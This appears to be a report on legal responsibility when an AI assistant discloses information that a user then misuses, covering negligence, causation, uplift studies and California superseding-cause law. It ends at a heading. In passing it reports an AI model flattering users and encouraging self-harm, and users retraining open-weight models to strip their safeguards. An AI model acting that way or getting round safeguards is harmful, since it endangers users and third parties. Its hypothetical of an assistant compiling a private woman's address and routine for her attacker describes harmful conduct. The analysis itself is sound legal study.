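# Who is responsible when an AI system discloses information that someone then misuses

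## The people involved and two example cases

When someone gets information from an AI system and uses it to injure another person, who is responsible is partly a legal question and partly an ethical one. Almost everyone agrees that the attacker is responsible. People disagree about whether responsibility also falls on whoever trained the model, whoever made it available to the attacker and, in some accounts, the model itself. Parts of the problem are old, and a good deal of law already covers people who sell tools, print manuals or answer strangers' questions. The AI version has now reached American courts in lawsuits over shootings against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

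Responsibility for misused information is harder to assign when an AI system disclosed it, partly because more people are involved. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) describe AI as an acute case of the "problem of many hands", because so many people influence how a system behaves that it is very hard to trace responsibility fairly to any one of them. It helps to start by identifying these people and what each could have known and done at the time.

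### From training to injury

The *developer* is the organisation that trains a model and decides how to release it. The *deployer* offers a service built on the model, such as a chat app or a shop's help desk. The *user* types the question and, in the cases that matter here, misuses the answer. The victim has usually never touched the system. One company may fill two of these roles, as OpenAI does when it runs ChatGPT on its own models. (The vocabulary is a trap for anyone who goes on to read company documents. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, "developer" means a customer who builds on those models, which is to say a deployer.)

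Before release, the developer knows more about the model than anyone else does, but nothing about the particular user or victim. It can leave material out of the training data, test the model for dangerous abilities, train it to refuse certain requests, or hold it back. The deployer gets involved later and knows who the service is for, which the developer may not. Within limits, the deployer chooses settings to suit those users, since a homework helper needs different settings from a tool for private investigators. Under its Model Spec, OpenAI ranks its own rules above the deployer's instructions and the deployer's above the user's, and it may insert messages that the deployer never sees. The company revised the Model Spec in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged.

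When the model answers, it has only the text in front of it, and sometimes not all of the conversation. According to the 2025 document, a model in software that a deployer builds on OpenAI's models cannot tell whether there is a separate end user. In ChatGPT, a very long conversation may lose some of its earlier parts, so a remark that revealed the user's purpose may be gone by the time the user asks for the information. On the other hand, Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes new guidance on using conversations and stored memories to work out what people intend. A model with months of a user's history has more evidence of what that user intends than a librarian has when answering a stranger.

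After the disclosure, only the user knows what he means to do and can decide not to do it. A developer that hosts the model can still look at the record. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the company monitors use, gives deployers moderation tools, and may cut off people who break the rules. But it sees only messages, not what happens outside the victim's house. The victim can usually do nothing at any of these moments, and she may not even find out later that an AI system was involved. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) illustrates this difficulty with a thief who uses a model to steal someone's bank login.

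### When anyone can download the model

A developer can look at records and cut people off only while it runs the model on its own computers. Some developers instead publish the model's weights, the parameters that "determine how the model generates outputs" (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). Anyone can then run a copy. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its model can monitor usage, limit its rate, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model after release. The developer can do none of this to a copy that someone has downloaded.

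Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. OpenAI gave up that option with gpt-oss-120b when it published the model's weights, which people have since been downloading more than three million times a month. A developer can publish a corrected version, but the correction only works where people downstream adopt it, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The developer also cannot trace a particular misuse back to its source, which makes it harder for a victim to prove where an answer came from.

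Users can also remove the safeguards. A filter outside the model is trivial to disable, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research in which further training on fewer than 100 examples undid protections inside the model. It is less clear how much this matters with ordinary users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to do it, and Tse and colleagues add that the largest models take so much computing power to run and retrain that the danger there lies mainly with well-resourced actors. But Casper and colleagues report that people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. An ordinary user can download one of these instead of retraining a model himself.

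As a result, the developer can control only what happens before release. The deployer may now be a company that hosts its own copy, perhaps after a series of people in several countries have each modified the model and passed it on. Or it may be the user, running the model on their own machine with nobody watching.

### The address case and the general-answer case

Two invented cases illustrate the rest of this report. In both, a developer trains and hosts a model, and a separate company, the deployer, uses it to build a general-purpose assistant with web search. A user asks the assistant a question, and the answer leads to someone else being harmed.

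In the *address case*, the user asks where a named woman lives and when she is usually at home. She is a private individual and does not know him. The assistant works out her address and daily routine from scattered details online and tells him. He goes to her home and attacks her.

In the *general-answer case*, the user asks how a common type of door lock works, and the assistant explains it correctly. Thousands of other people, such as tenants, apprentices, hobbyists and crime writers, ask the same thing and do nothing wrong with the answer. This user breaks into a house using what he learned and injures the man who lives there.

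Anyone reviewing the address answer could have named the person at risk before any harm occurred, but nobody reviewing the lock explanation could have named the man in the house. Refusing to explain locks also does more harm than refusing to give out private addresses. Some people have a good reason to want a private address, such as finding an old friend, but most users would never notice if an assistant refused all of these requests. An assistant that won't explain locks withholds useful information from thousands of people in order to hinder one.

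It is also easier to write a rule for addresses. In the 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI tells its models to refuse requests for private information about people "even if the information is available somewhere online", and Mowshowitz notes that the 2026 version emphasizes privacy more when explaining the purpose of its highest-ranking rules. A rule of that kind can't identify the burglar, because his question reads the same as everyone else's unless something else in the conversation reveals his intent.

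The two cases also differ when a model's weights can be downloaded. How a lock works is general knowledge that a model learns in training, so every copy includes it. A private person's current address and routine probably aren't in the weights, so the assistant would have to look them up. Whoever connects the model to a search tool therefore keeps some control even when the developer has none.

### Four questions in one

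"Who is responsible?" can mean at least four things: who is morally to blame, who must compensate the victim, whom the state may punish, and who should have prevented the harm.

Porter and colleagues, borrowing from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, separate several senses of "responsible". A person is causally responsible for an injury just by being one of its many causes. Moral responsibility also requires that the person could have acted otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen what would happen. Blame further requires that the person fell short of a moral duty or of the care people owe one another. Legal liability may be civil, which usually means paying compensation, or criminal, which means punishment and generally requires both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. Lastly, people are responsible for the duties that come with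 their roles. For these, *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) asks whose duty it was to do something about the problem.

The answers can be different people. In a more detailed version of the address case, the developer trained its model to be cautious about addresses but not to refuse outright, and left the rest to the deployer's privacy filter. An engineer at the deployer turns the filter off to fix a bug and forgets to turn it back on. The user asks his question that afternoon.

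The user is to blame, and the state may punish him. He also owes the victim compensation, but the debt is worth little to her if he is in prison with no money. The engineer was careless, so perhaps she deserves some blame, though far less than he does. She did not intend to help him, and the crime of assisting an offender ordinarily requires that intention. Her employer, the deployer, may still have to pay, because employers are liable for their staff's negligence at work. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that this "vicarious" responsibility does not depend on having contributed to the harm, so the deployer could have to pay even if nobody blames its managers. Responsibility for prevention arguably falls on the developer, which could have trained the model to refuse instead of relying on a filter that someone else controlled. That could be true even if the developer's choice was neither wicked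 nor careless.

The model produced the answer, so it was a cause. But Porter and colleagues write that no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, and that the dominant view among philosophers is that they are not moral agents either. On that account, a model can have a task, such as withholding addresses, but not a duty, so only the people and companies involved can be blamed, sued or punished.

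Legislators have separate tools for the three legal questions. Van der Merwe and colleagues list these tools as rules that companies must follow in advance, penalties for breaking those rules, and damages once harm has occurred. A fine goes to the government and doesn't pay the victim's hospital bill. A company can also owe damages without having broken any regulation.

### What the victim would have to prove

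Compensation comes mostly through tort law, the law under which injured people sue those who injured them, and the most common claim is *negligence*, or carelessness that causes harm. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, divides it into duty, breach, factual cause, proximate cause and injury, and the victim has to show that her claim is more likely true than not. (Lists vary. Goldberg and Zipursky (2001), in *The Restatement (Third) and the Place of Duty in Negligence Law*, found all but perhaps two American states using four elements, which usually means treating the two kinds of cause as one.)

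A *duty of care* is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure others. Courts now define it broadly, and defendants seldom contest it. However, people generally have no duty to stop a third person from doing harm, and in both invented cases a third person does the harm. A duty can still arise in particular circumstances, such as when someone has custody of the third person or has actively increased the danger. The two sides would argue over whether the assistant's answer actively increased the danger.

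*Breach* means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. The standard is objective, so inexperience does not excuse a hobbyist, and following industry practice is not a complete defence if the whole industry is lax. In the address case, the lawyers would argue about whether reasonable care was taken with the filter. In the general-answer case, the victim would have to say what a careful company would have done differently with a question that thousands of people ask innocently.

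*Factual cause* usually depends on the but-for test, which is whether the injury would have happened but for the breach. Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence* defines the test more exactly, as whether the victim would still have been injured if the careless act were replaced with what a reasonable person would have done. The comparison in the address case is therefore with an assistant whose filter works, rather than with no chatbot at all. If the user would have found the address on a people-search site ten minutes later, factual cause would be hard to prove.

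*Scope of liability* means that a careless person is liable only for injuries of the same general type as a reasonable person would have foreseen. The traditional name for this limit is "proximate cause", which the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law that the American Law Institute adopted in 2010, replaced with "scope of liability" (Steenson, 2023). The user's own decision to attack is relevant here because a later person's act can sometimes relieve an earlier person of liability.

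Finally, there must be an *injury*, typically to a person's body or property. If the woman in the address case had moved away the month before and the user had found an empty flat, she would ordinarily have no negligence claim, even though the deployer would have been just as careless. Even fright is often not enough without physical harm.

Under *strict liability*, the victim doesn't have to prove breach. She still has to show that the defendant's activity caused her injury, but it doesn't matter why the filter was off or whether there was one. Courts have traditionally applied the rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a populated area. They consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. They are slow to add new activities, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, and they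 typically won't apply the rule to a manufacturer once the dangerous object has left its hands. A developer that had published its model's weights would presumably argue that this limit applies to it too.

*Product liability* depends on whether the product was defective, rather than on what the company did. Here, the alleged defect would be that the assistant hands out private addresses. People often call this form of liability strict. Choi writes that it began that way, but that courts now decide most of it by asking what was reasonable, much as they do in negligence, and that the mixture varies by state. It also applies only if an AI model counts as a product. In 2024 the most common view appeared to be that software did not count unless it came inside a physical product, though van der Merwe and colleagues thought it quite possible that some states would decide otherwise for AI. People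 disagree about which of these rules should govern AI. A hosted assistant, which teams of people manage and adjust from day to day, looks a good deal like a service, while a set of downloaded weights looks more like a finished article. Choi sees a risk in treating a model as finished on release, because its maker may then disclaim responsibility for whatever happens next.

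## Whether the answer made a difference to the harm

Negligence, strict liability and product liability treat fault differently, but all require the victim to connect her injury to something the defendant did or supplied. The usual test is whether the injury would have happened without it. If not, it is a "but-for" cause, and an injury can have many of these. If the attack in the address case depended on the assistant's answer, it also depended on the user's decision, the car he drove there in, and the websites that published the details. So the answer can be a but-for cause without being the main one, and the user's decision doesn't stop it from being a cause. Whether that decision still ends the company's liability is a separate question, which only comes up if the answer made a difference.

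The difference must have come from the careless part of the company's conduct, which in the address case is the disabled filter. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that scholars sometimes call this "tortious-aspect causation". With the filter on, the user might have given up, or gone to a flat the victim had left years ago. Disabling the filter made a difference unless he would have found the right address without the assistant.

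In the general-answer case, the man's claim fails if a careful company would also have explained how the lock works, because the burglary would still have happened. This is true even if the burglar could have learned about locks nowhere else. The man's claim would be stronger if the user had mentioned whose door he meant to open, because a careful assistant might well have declined to answer.

A similar difficulty affects claims that a developer tested its model too little. The victim has to show that more testing would have exposed the problem and that the developer would then have changed the model or held it back. Ramakrishnan attributes this point to the law professor Gabriel Weil, who concludes that developers should be strictly liable because nobody can trace the chain of causes inside a model. Ramakrishnan thinks courts can handle these cases under negligence law, because they have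 often required less proof of causation when victims faced this kind of obstacle.

### Information that was already public

The most common defence is that the user could have found the same information elsewhere. OpenAI has used this defence in response to a lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University. Brown (2026) argues it more fully in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, writing that the gunman could easily have found everything he asked about with a basic internet search, and that a motivated criminal won't give up because a chatbot refuses to answer.

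But-for causation depends on whether this particular person would have found the information, understood it and used it in time without the AI system's answer. The information's presence on public pages is evidence that they would have, but the strength of that evidence depends on the information.

In the lock case, the question's popularity is very good evidence that the burglar could have found the answer elsewhere. When thousands of people ask the same question, many others will have published answers to it, and anyone who can type the question into an assistant can type it into a search engine. Without the assistant, finding the answer would probably have taken the burglar only a few minutes longer.

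The argument that the user could have found the information anyway is much weaker for the address. Suppose the woman's street appeared on one page, under a name that dozens of other women share, and her habits appeared on another page that didn't mention the street. The assistant selected the pages about the right woman and combined them. It may also have corrected an outdated address, and if the user had said which days he was free, it could have tailored the answer to those days. Every fact was public, but no page contained the combined answer until the assistant wrote it. A patient and skilled searcher could have done the same work, so the dispute is about whether this user was patient and skilled enough. Several evenings of searching would also have given him chances to drop the idea.

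Brown's point about motivated criminals is therefore true of only some criminals. A court needs a way to estimate how likely it is that the user in the case would have succeeded without the AI system's answer.

### How likely it is that the answer mattered

Call the probability that the crime would succeed without the answer p0, and the probability that it would succeed with the answer p1. Assume for now that the answer never hinders anyone. Once the crime has succeeded, the chance that the answer made the difference is

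(p1 − p0) / p1

Suppose a plan has a 15% chance of success without the answer (p0 = 0.15) and a 20% chance with it (p1 = 0.20). Of 100 users who have this plan and get the answer, 20 succeed, and 15 of those would have succeeded without it. The answer made the difference for the other five, or 25% of those who succeeded. Nobody can tell which five they were, so for any one victim the chance that the answer mattered is 25%, and she loses if she must prove that it more likely than not did.

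Now suppose p0 is 0.05 and p1 is still 0.20. Twenty users succeed again, but only five of them would have done so without the answer. The other 15 needed it, so there is a 75% chance that a given success depended on the answer, and the victim wins on this point.

If p0 were 0.10, the chance would be exactly half, which is just short of "more likely than not". In general, (p1 − p0) / p1 exceeds one half only when p1 is more than twice p0, which means the answer must have more than doubled the risk.

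This test has some odd consequences. If an answer raises the chance of success from 5% to 20% and the attack succeeds, there is a 75% chance that the answer made the difference. An answer that raises it from 80% to 95% adds as many percentage points, but the chance that it made the difference is only about 16%. No answer can double the chance of success for a user who already had a better than even chance, so the company is less likely to be liable when it helps a more capable attacker. Liability is also all or nothing. If a company's answers always raised the risk from 15% to 20%, they would cause a quarter of the resulting injuries, but the company would pay for none of them. If they always raised it from 5% to 20%, the company would pay for all of them, including the quarter that would have happened anyway.

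American courts have used this arithmetic in lawsuits over drugs and chemicals, where the ratio of p1 to p0 is called the relative risk. *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a list of such decisions on the legal blog Schachtman Law, includes one from 2001. In that case, a federal court in New York excluded expert testimony against Baxter Healthcare and noted that studies would have to show a relative risk above two to be sufficient.

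Both assumptions behind the formula can fail. An assistant's bad advice sometimes causes users who would have succeeded alone to fail, and the formula then gives too low a figure. If bad advice misleads two of the 15 who would have succeeded alone, only 13 of the 20 successes would have happened anyway, so the answer was needed for seven instead of five.

The other assumption concerns time. The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide for American judges, warns that the doubling rule can mislead when an exposure only brings forward a disease that the patient would have developed later. Schachtman Law, in *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), disputes this, arguing that researchers can calculate the relative risk within specific periods. The period matters just as much for a crime. If the user would have found the woman's address by himself in three weeks, the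 answer didn't change whether he could find her within a month, but it did allow him to find her that day. The delay could have mattered, because in three weeks she might have moved or he might have changed his mind.

### Other places the user could have gone

The value of p0 depends largely on substitutes. If this assistant had refused, the user could have tried another company's assistant, a downloaded model, a search engine or a book. A California appeal court considered an equivalent problem for cars in *Talbott v. Csakany* (1988). The Csakanys had given their daughter and her husband a car as a wedding present even though, according to the complaint, they knew he often drove drunk. He later killed Cheri Ann Talbott while driving drunk, and her estate sued the Csakanys.

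The court was willing in principle to hold people liable for such a gift. In its view, the wrong lies in giving a habitual drunk driver "a means to cause injury not otherwise available". But it dismissed the claim because the estate had not alleged that the driver would otherwise have lacked "ready access" to a vehicle, and the estate admitted that it knew of no facts suggesting so. *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) describes this requirement as a very demanding burden of proof.

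This requirement is demanding mainly because the victim had to show that there was no substitute, and she can't see most of the relevant facts about the driver's life. But the court did consider access in practice. It contrasted the case with *Kahlenberg v. Goldstein*, a 1981 Maryland decision about a father who bought his son a car. The son earned very little and got money from his father several times a week, so a jury could reasonably conclude that he would not have had the car otherwise. The fact that cars were for sale all over Maryland did not help the father. By the same reasoning, a company that disclosed an address should need more than the existence of search engines to argue that its answer made no difference.

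The but-for test works badly when several causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. In the standard example, two people carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. Each person can truthfully say that the house would have burned without him. Courts generally reject this excuse and treat both fires as causes. If the user had asked two assistants for the woman's address and both had told him before he set out, it seems right to treat both companies' disclosures as causes too.

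Usually, though, he asks only one assistant. The others would have told him, but they never did, so they did not cause the harm. This is closer to *Talbott*, where the driver got his car from one source and the question was whether he could have got one from another. The objection to letting the company off is that if five companies run equally careless assistants, each can say that the other four would have answered, and the victim can't recover from any of them. Each company also becomes safer from lawsuits as more of its competitors become careless.

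A company could reply that this is how the test works. Had it been careful, the woman would still have been attacked, so it would be paying for an injury it could not have prevented. The disagreement is about whether a court should take the other companies' carelessness as given. A court could instead count only substitutes that would have been available if everyone had taken reasonable care. A company that gave a general answer about locks could still point to a library book, but a company that gave out an address could not rely on competitors whose filters were also broken. The court would then be comparing what happened with a world in which everybody was careful, which may be very unlike the real one. That still seems better than a rule that protects careless companies because many others are careless too, but *Talbott* doesn't support it, because the court there asked only whether the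 driver could have got a car, not whether someone else would have been careless to give him one.

Courts have made causation easier to prove in a related situation. Women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy often could not show which company had made the pills, and some courts let them recover damages from the manufacturers according to market share. Ramakrishnan cites this as the best-known example. But the uncertainty in those cases was over whose product had caused the injury. When a user has a saved conversation with one assistant, it is clear whose answer he used, and the doubt is over whether he needed it to cause the harm.

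### What controlled studies have found

Researchers have started to measure how much AI adds beyond other sources. They call this "uplift", which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access. The most relevant studies are those that let the comparison group search the web, because they test the public-availability defence.

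*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of practical laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone, and gave them eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks without human help. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which is not a meaningful difference. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

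So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When the researchers later pooled the results across tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The formula then gives a 30% chance that AI made the difference in a given success, or 62% at the top of the range. At the bottom of the range, AI made success less likely. The trial therefore can't rule out that AI more than doubled the chance of success, but it makes a tenfold increase very unlikely.

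Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a far larger effect when people worked entirely at a computer. Ten participants had non-scientific backgrounds and did some tasks with AI and others without. The other 47 had scientific or technical training, and each worked either with AI or without it. People working without AI could search the web but could not use the AI summaries in the search results. On difficult biology questions and problems, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a range from 2.63 to 6.87. The formula would give 76% if accuracy on a test were the same as success in a crime.

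It isn't the same thing, and the sample was small. Participants also knew which condition they were in, which may have affected how hard they tried. Still, the result counts against treating public availability as a complete defence, because people in the comparison group had ample time and the whole public web and did much worse.

Errors in the AI's advice may explain part of the contrast between the two studies. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the conversations and notebooks from the laboratory trial. They found that the mid-2025 models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. A court hearing a case about a current model should be cautious about relying on a null result from an older one.

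*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which half of 157 participants were assigned to use AI on computer security exercises and half to work without it. Most differences in completion rates for whole exercises were not statistically significant. On the easiest exercise, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical experience. It helped novices most with the first questions, which the researchers attributed to a mixture of basic skills and the motivation to continue. This is some evidence that not everyone who wants to do something will persist until they find a way.

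The formula needs the starting rate as well as the 18-point rise. A rise from 5% to 23% would give a 78% chance that AI made the difference, while a rise from 60% to 78% would give a 23% chance.

AI can also beat ordinary search on harmless everyday tasks. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Reduces Student Coding Retention* (2026) describes an experiment at the University of New South Wales in which 55 computer science students did introductory programming tasks with either ChatGPT or conventional web search. Students averaged 89% with ChatGPT and 69% with search, even though introductory programming is about as well documented on the web as any subject. However, the difference in average marks does not show how many students could do a task only because they had ChatGPT.

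### From an average to one user

Averages like these can show whether a type of help tends to matter and can rule out extreme claims from either side, but they can't show whether a particular burglar needed the answer. They can also hide real differences between studies. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) pools 1,955 comparisons between people working with AI and people working alone. AI improved performance by about half a standard deviation on average, but around 93% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance.

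The evidence doesn't yet show how to adjust the average for what is known about the user, such as his experience. The security trial suggests that novices gain more than technical people. But in the one laboratory task with enough successes to compare, Hong and colleagues found no sign that the benefit depended on reasoning ability, experience in biology or earlier use of AI.

Guessing p0 and p1 is no better. According to *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group in the laboratory trial to succeed and 27% of the group with AI. Those figures would have given a 56% chance that AI made the difference, enough for a victim to win. In the trial, 6.6% of the internet-only group and 5.2% of the AI group succeeded. The forecasters were predicting average results in a planned experiment, whereas a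 jury would have to make the same kind of guess about one man.

These trials also compared participants using AI with a control group that had no AI at all, whereas a court compares the careless assistant with a careful one. A user whom a careful assistant refuses can still rephrase the request or try other assistants. In the security trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. Comparing AI with no AI may therefore exaggerate what one company's lapse added.

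Evidence about the individual is usually more useful. His search history may show that he spent a week failing to find the address, or that he already had it before he opened the assistant. If the assistant gave the wrong flat number and he knocked at that door first, he was plainly using its answer. That wouldn't prove he needed the answer, but together with a week of failed searches it would come close.

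When the evidence is unclear, a court may not insist on the doubling rule. Ramakrishnan explains that judges are often more lenient about causation when the defendant was clearly careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it raises the risk of a certain type of accident, and that type of accident happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. This would greatly help the woman in the address case, since the reason for withholding private addresses is that someone might use them to find and hurt people. It would do little for the man in the general-answer case, because he can't easily show that explaining a lock was negligent.

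Other forms of leniency are harder to justify in cases of misuse. When a company has failed to warn of a danger, courts may presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. That is reasonable for someone who wanted to avoid being hurt, but there is no similar reason to presume that a stalker would have given up if the AI system had refused to answer.

To prove causation, the victim must show which model the user consulted, which is harder when the weights are public. Ramakrishnan points out that this requirement gives developers a perverse reason to make the weights public, even though that is the riskier kind of release. Under negligence law, he adds, a developer must weigh that advantage against the chance that a jury will find the release itself careless.

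## When another person's choice ends liability

If the woman in the address case proves that her attacker needed the assistant's answer, the deployer will argue that he chose to attack her, and that she should sue over his choice rather than the disabled filter. Many people find this persuasive. According to *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others*, law students usually start out doubting that a merely careless person should ever pay for someone else's crime, and legal doctrine reflects the same doubt. American courts once came close to treating a later crime as an automatic defence. Most now ask what the careless person should have expected, but they disagree about how far that change goes.

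An *intervening cause* is an act or event that comes between the defendant's conduct and the injury. A *superseding cause* is an intervening cause that relieves the defendant of liability. The user's attack is an intervening cause, so the dispute is whether it is also a superseding cause.

### The search for a final cause

According to the Third Restatement, judges in the older cases assumed that every injury had one "final" cause and that only the person responsible for that cause could be liable. Goldberg and Zipursky illustrate this with an engineer who drives a train towards a road crossing and carelessly fails to sound the horn. In one version, a driver who isn't paying attention drives onto the tracks and the train kills him. In the other, he has stopped safely, but a careless motorist runs into his car and pushes it in front of the train. The horn would have saved him in both versions.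 Under the old approach the engineer was not liable in either, because somebody else's carelessness came after his.

By that reasoning, neither company in the address case could ever be liable, however careless it had been, because the attacker acted last.

The Second Restatement, the 1965 predecessor of the Third, is less rigid. Its section 442 lists six considerations, which appear in the notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a standard jury instruction. Three concern how the later event relates to the original carelessness: whether it brought about a different kind of harm, whether it looks extraordinary in hindsight, and whether it was independent of the situation the careless person had created. The other three concern whoever intervened: whether the event was due to a person's act or failure to act, whether that act was a wrong that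 makes the person liable to the victim, and how culpable the person was.

These considerations conflict in the address case. The attacker acted deliberately, and what he did was far worse than forgetting to turn a filter back on. But the assistant had told him where to go and when, and an attack at home is an obvious danger of telling a stranger those things. Section 442 doesn't weight the considerations, so on its own it would leave a court a good deal of freedom.

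The two rules for crimes are more definite, and the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a companion instruction, quotes both. Under section 448, a crime is a superseding cause even if the defendant's negligence created the opportunity for it, unless the defendant realised, or should have realised, that such an opportunity might arise and that somebody might take it. Under section 449, if the likelihood of another person's act is one of the hazards that make the defendant negligent, that act does not prevent liability, even if it is criminal.

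Section 449 comes close to deciding the address case. The main reason to withhold a private address is the danger of an attack, so an attack can't reasonably excuse a company that failed to withhold the address.

Courts moved away from the older view unevenly. In *Kane v. Hartford Accident and Indemnity Co.* (1979), a California appeal court wrote that the rule treating every intervening crime as superseding had lost its "dogmatic rigidity". In *Koepke v. Loo* (1993), another California appeal court wrote that criminal conduct will "ordinarily" supersede any earlier negligence. The Judicial Council of California quotes both decisions as authority for the same instruction.

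### The risks that made the conduct careless

The Third Restatement drops the term "superseding cause" and instead limits a careless person's liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless (section 29). Section 34 applies the same limit when a force of nature or another person's independent act also contributed to the harm.

This reverses both results at the crossing. The horn was meant to prevent collisions, even when a driver is inattentive or another motorist is clumsy, so the engineer can be liable in both versions. The jury then divides the damages among those at fault.

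Goldberg and Zipursky add a car manufacturer to show what section 34 leaves out. A defect makes the car stall on the tracks. In one version, the engineer has plenty of time to stop, but he is in a foul temper and deliberately runs the driver down. In the other, a sinkhole opens under the stalled car and swallows it. The manufacturer is not liable in either case. Under section 34, this is because neither event is among the risks that make it careless to build a car that stalls. On this account, the engineer's malice matters only because it is as improbable as the sinkhole, and it makes no difference that he killed the driver on purpose.

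If that is right, a user's crime protects an AI company from liability only when the crime falls outside the risks that made the company's conduct careless. The attack in the address case falls within those risks. In the general-answer case, if a reasonable company would also have explained how the lock works, then no risk made the explanation careless, so there is no need to ask whether the burglary falls within one.

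Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits" someone else's misconduct. Under section 37, a person whose conduct has not created a risk of physical harm has no duty to prevent that harm unless a recognised exception applies. Supplying the address helps create the risk of an attack, so the ordinary duty of care covers it. If the assistant refuses and the user says he will find the woman anyway, the deployer has not added to the danger. If it then did nothing, it would be liable to her only if one of the exceptions gave it a duty to act.

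H2O's *Proximate Cause*, a chapter of an online casebook, concludes that the two Restatements reach much the same results through different reasoning. That seems correct for the address case. Goldberg and Zipursky consider the change much more important, partly because it affects whether a judge or a jury decides. A judge could use a rule about final causes to dismiss a claim before trial, but a jury ordinarily decides the extent of the risks that made someone's conduct careless.

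### What a California jury would have to decide

California still uses the term "superseding cause." Instruction 432 covers a third party's later misconduct in general, and the defendant must prove all four of its elements. The elements apply to the two example cases roughly as follows.

| What the company must prove | Address case | General-answer case |
|---|---|---|
| The user acted after the company did | Yes | Yes |
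| A reasonable person would consider his conduct a highly unusual or extraordinary response to the situation | Doubtful, since stalkers do look for addresses | Arguable, since thousands of people ask and do nothing wrong |
| The company did not know, and had no reason to expect, that he would act wrongfully | Difficult, since the filter was there because some users would | Probably, unless he revealed his plans |
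| The harm was of a different kind from what the company could reasonably have expected | No | Probably not, since burglary is the obvious way to misuse an explanation of locks |

The company would therefore lose this defence in the address case and could easily lose it in the general-answer case too, on the last element. But a court considers the defence only after finding that the company was negligent and that the injury would not have happened otherwise, as a California court explained in *Ewart v. Southern California Gas Co.* (1965). A company that only explained a lock is protected because giving the explanation was reasonable. If giving it had been careless for some reason, the burglar's crime might not protect the company from liability.

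The word "extraordinary" can also mislead a jury. In *Campodonico v. State Auto Parks* (1970), a California court pointed out that it could mean either very improbable or unlike anything an ordinary person would do. Only the first is the legal meaning. The second would excuse nearly everyone who carelessly exposed somebody to a crime, since an ordinary person would not, for example, attack someone after learning their address.

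Instruction 433 is meant for crimes and intentional wrongs, so it is probably the one a jury would hear in both example cases. Under it, the company must prove that the user committed such an act, if anyone disputes this, and that he did so after the company's own conduct. It must also prove that it did not know, and could not reasonably have foreseen, that someone would be likely to take advantage of the situation in this way. It does not have to prove that the harm was of an unexpected kind.

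Instruction 433 is therefore more favorable to defendants, and *Collins v. Navistar* (2013) describes its standard as "heightened foreseeability". A company that explained a lock could argue that burglary was conceivable but not likely. The deployer in the address case would have more difficulty, because under *Kane* a crime is not superseding if it involves a particular, foreseeable hazard to a member of a foreseeable class of people. A woman named in the user's question is about as foreseeable a victim as there could be. How specific the company's foresight must be is a separate question, and it matters a great deal when a service has millions of users.

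A jury that accepts the defence awards the victim nothing from that company. If the jury rejects it, the company cannot escape liability by showing that the attacker was more to blame. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2003), a negligent defendant whose conduct was a substantial factor in the harm cannot avoid responsibility just because another person's conduct was also a substantial factor.

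The woman might do better by claiming that the assistant was a defective product. In *Collins*, somebody threw a piece of concrete at a truck, and the plaintiffs blamed the design of the windshield. The court held that the jury should not have heard instruction 433, because its standard doesn't apply to a design claim and because the thrower had not taken advantage of the alleged defect. The deployer could try to distinguish *Collins* because the user in the address case did take advantage of the missing filter, even if he never knew there had been one.

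### Whether enabling a crime is ordinary negligence

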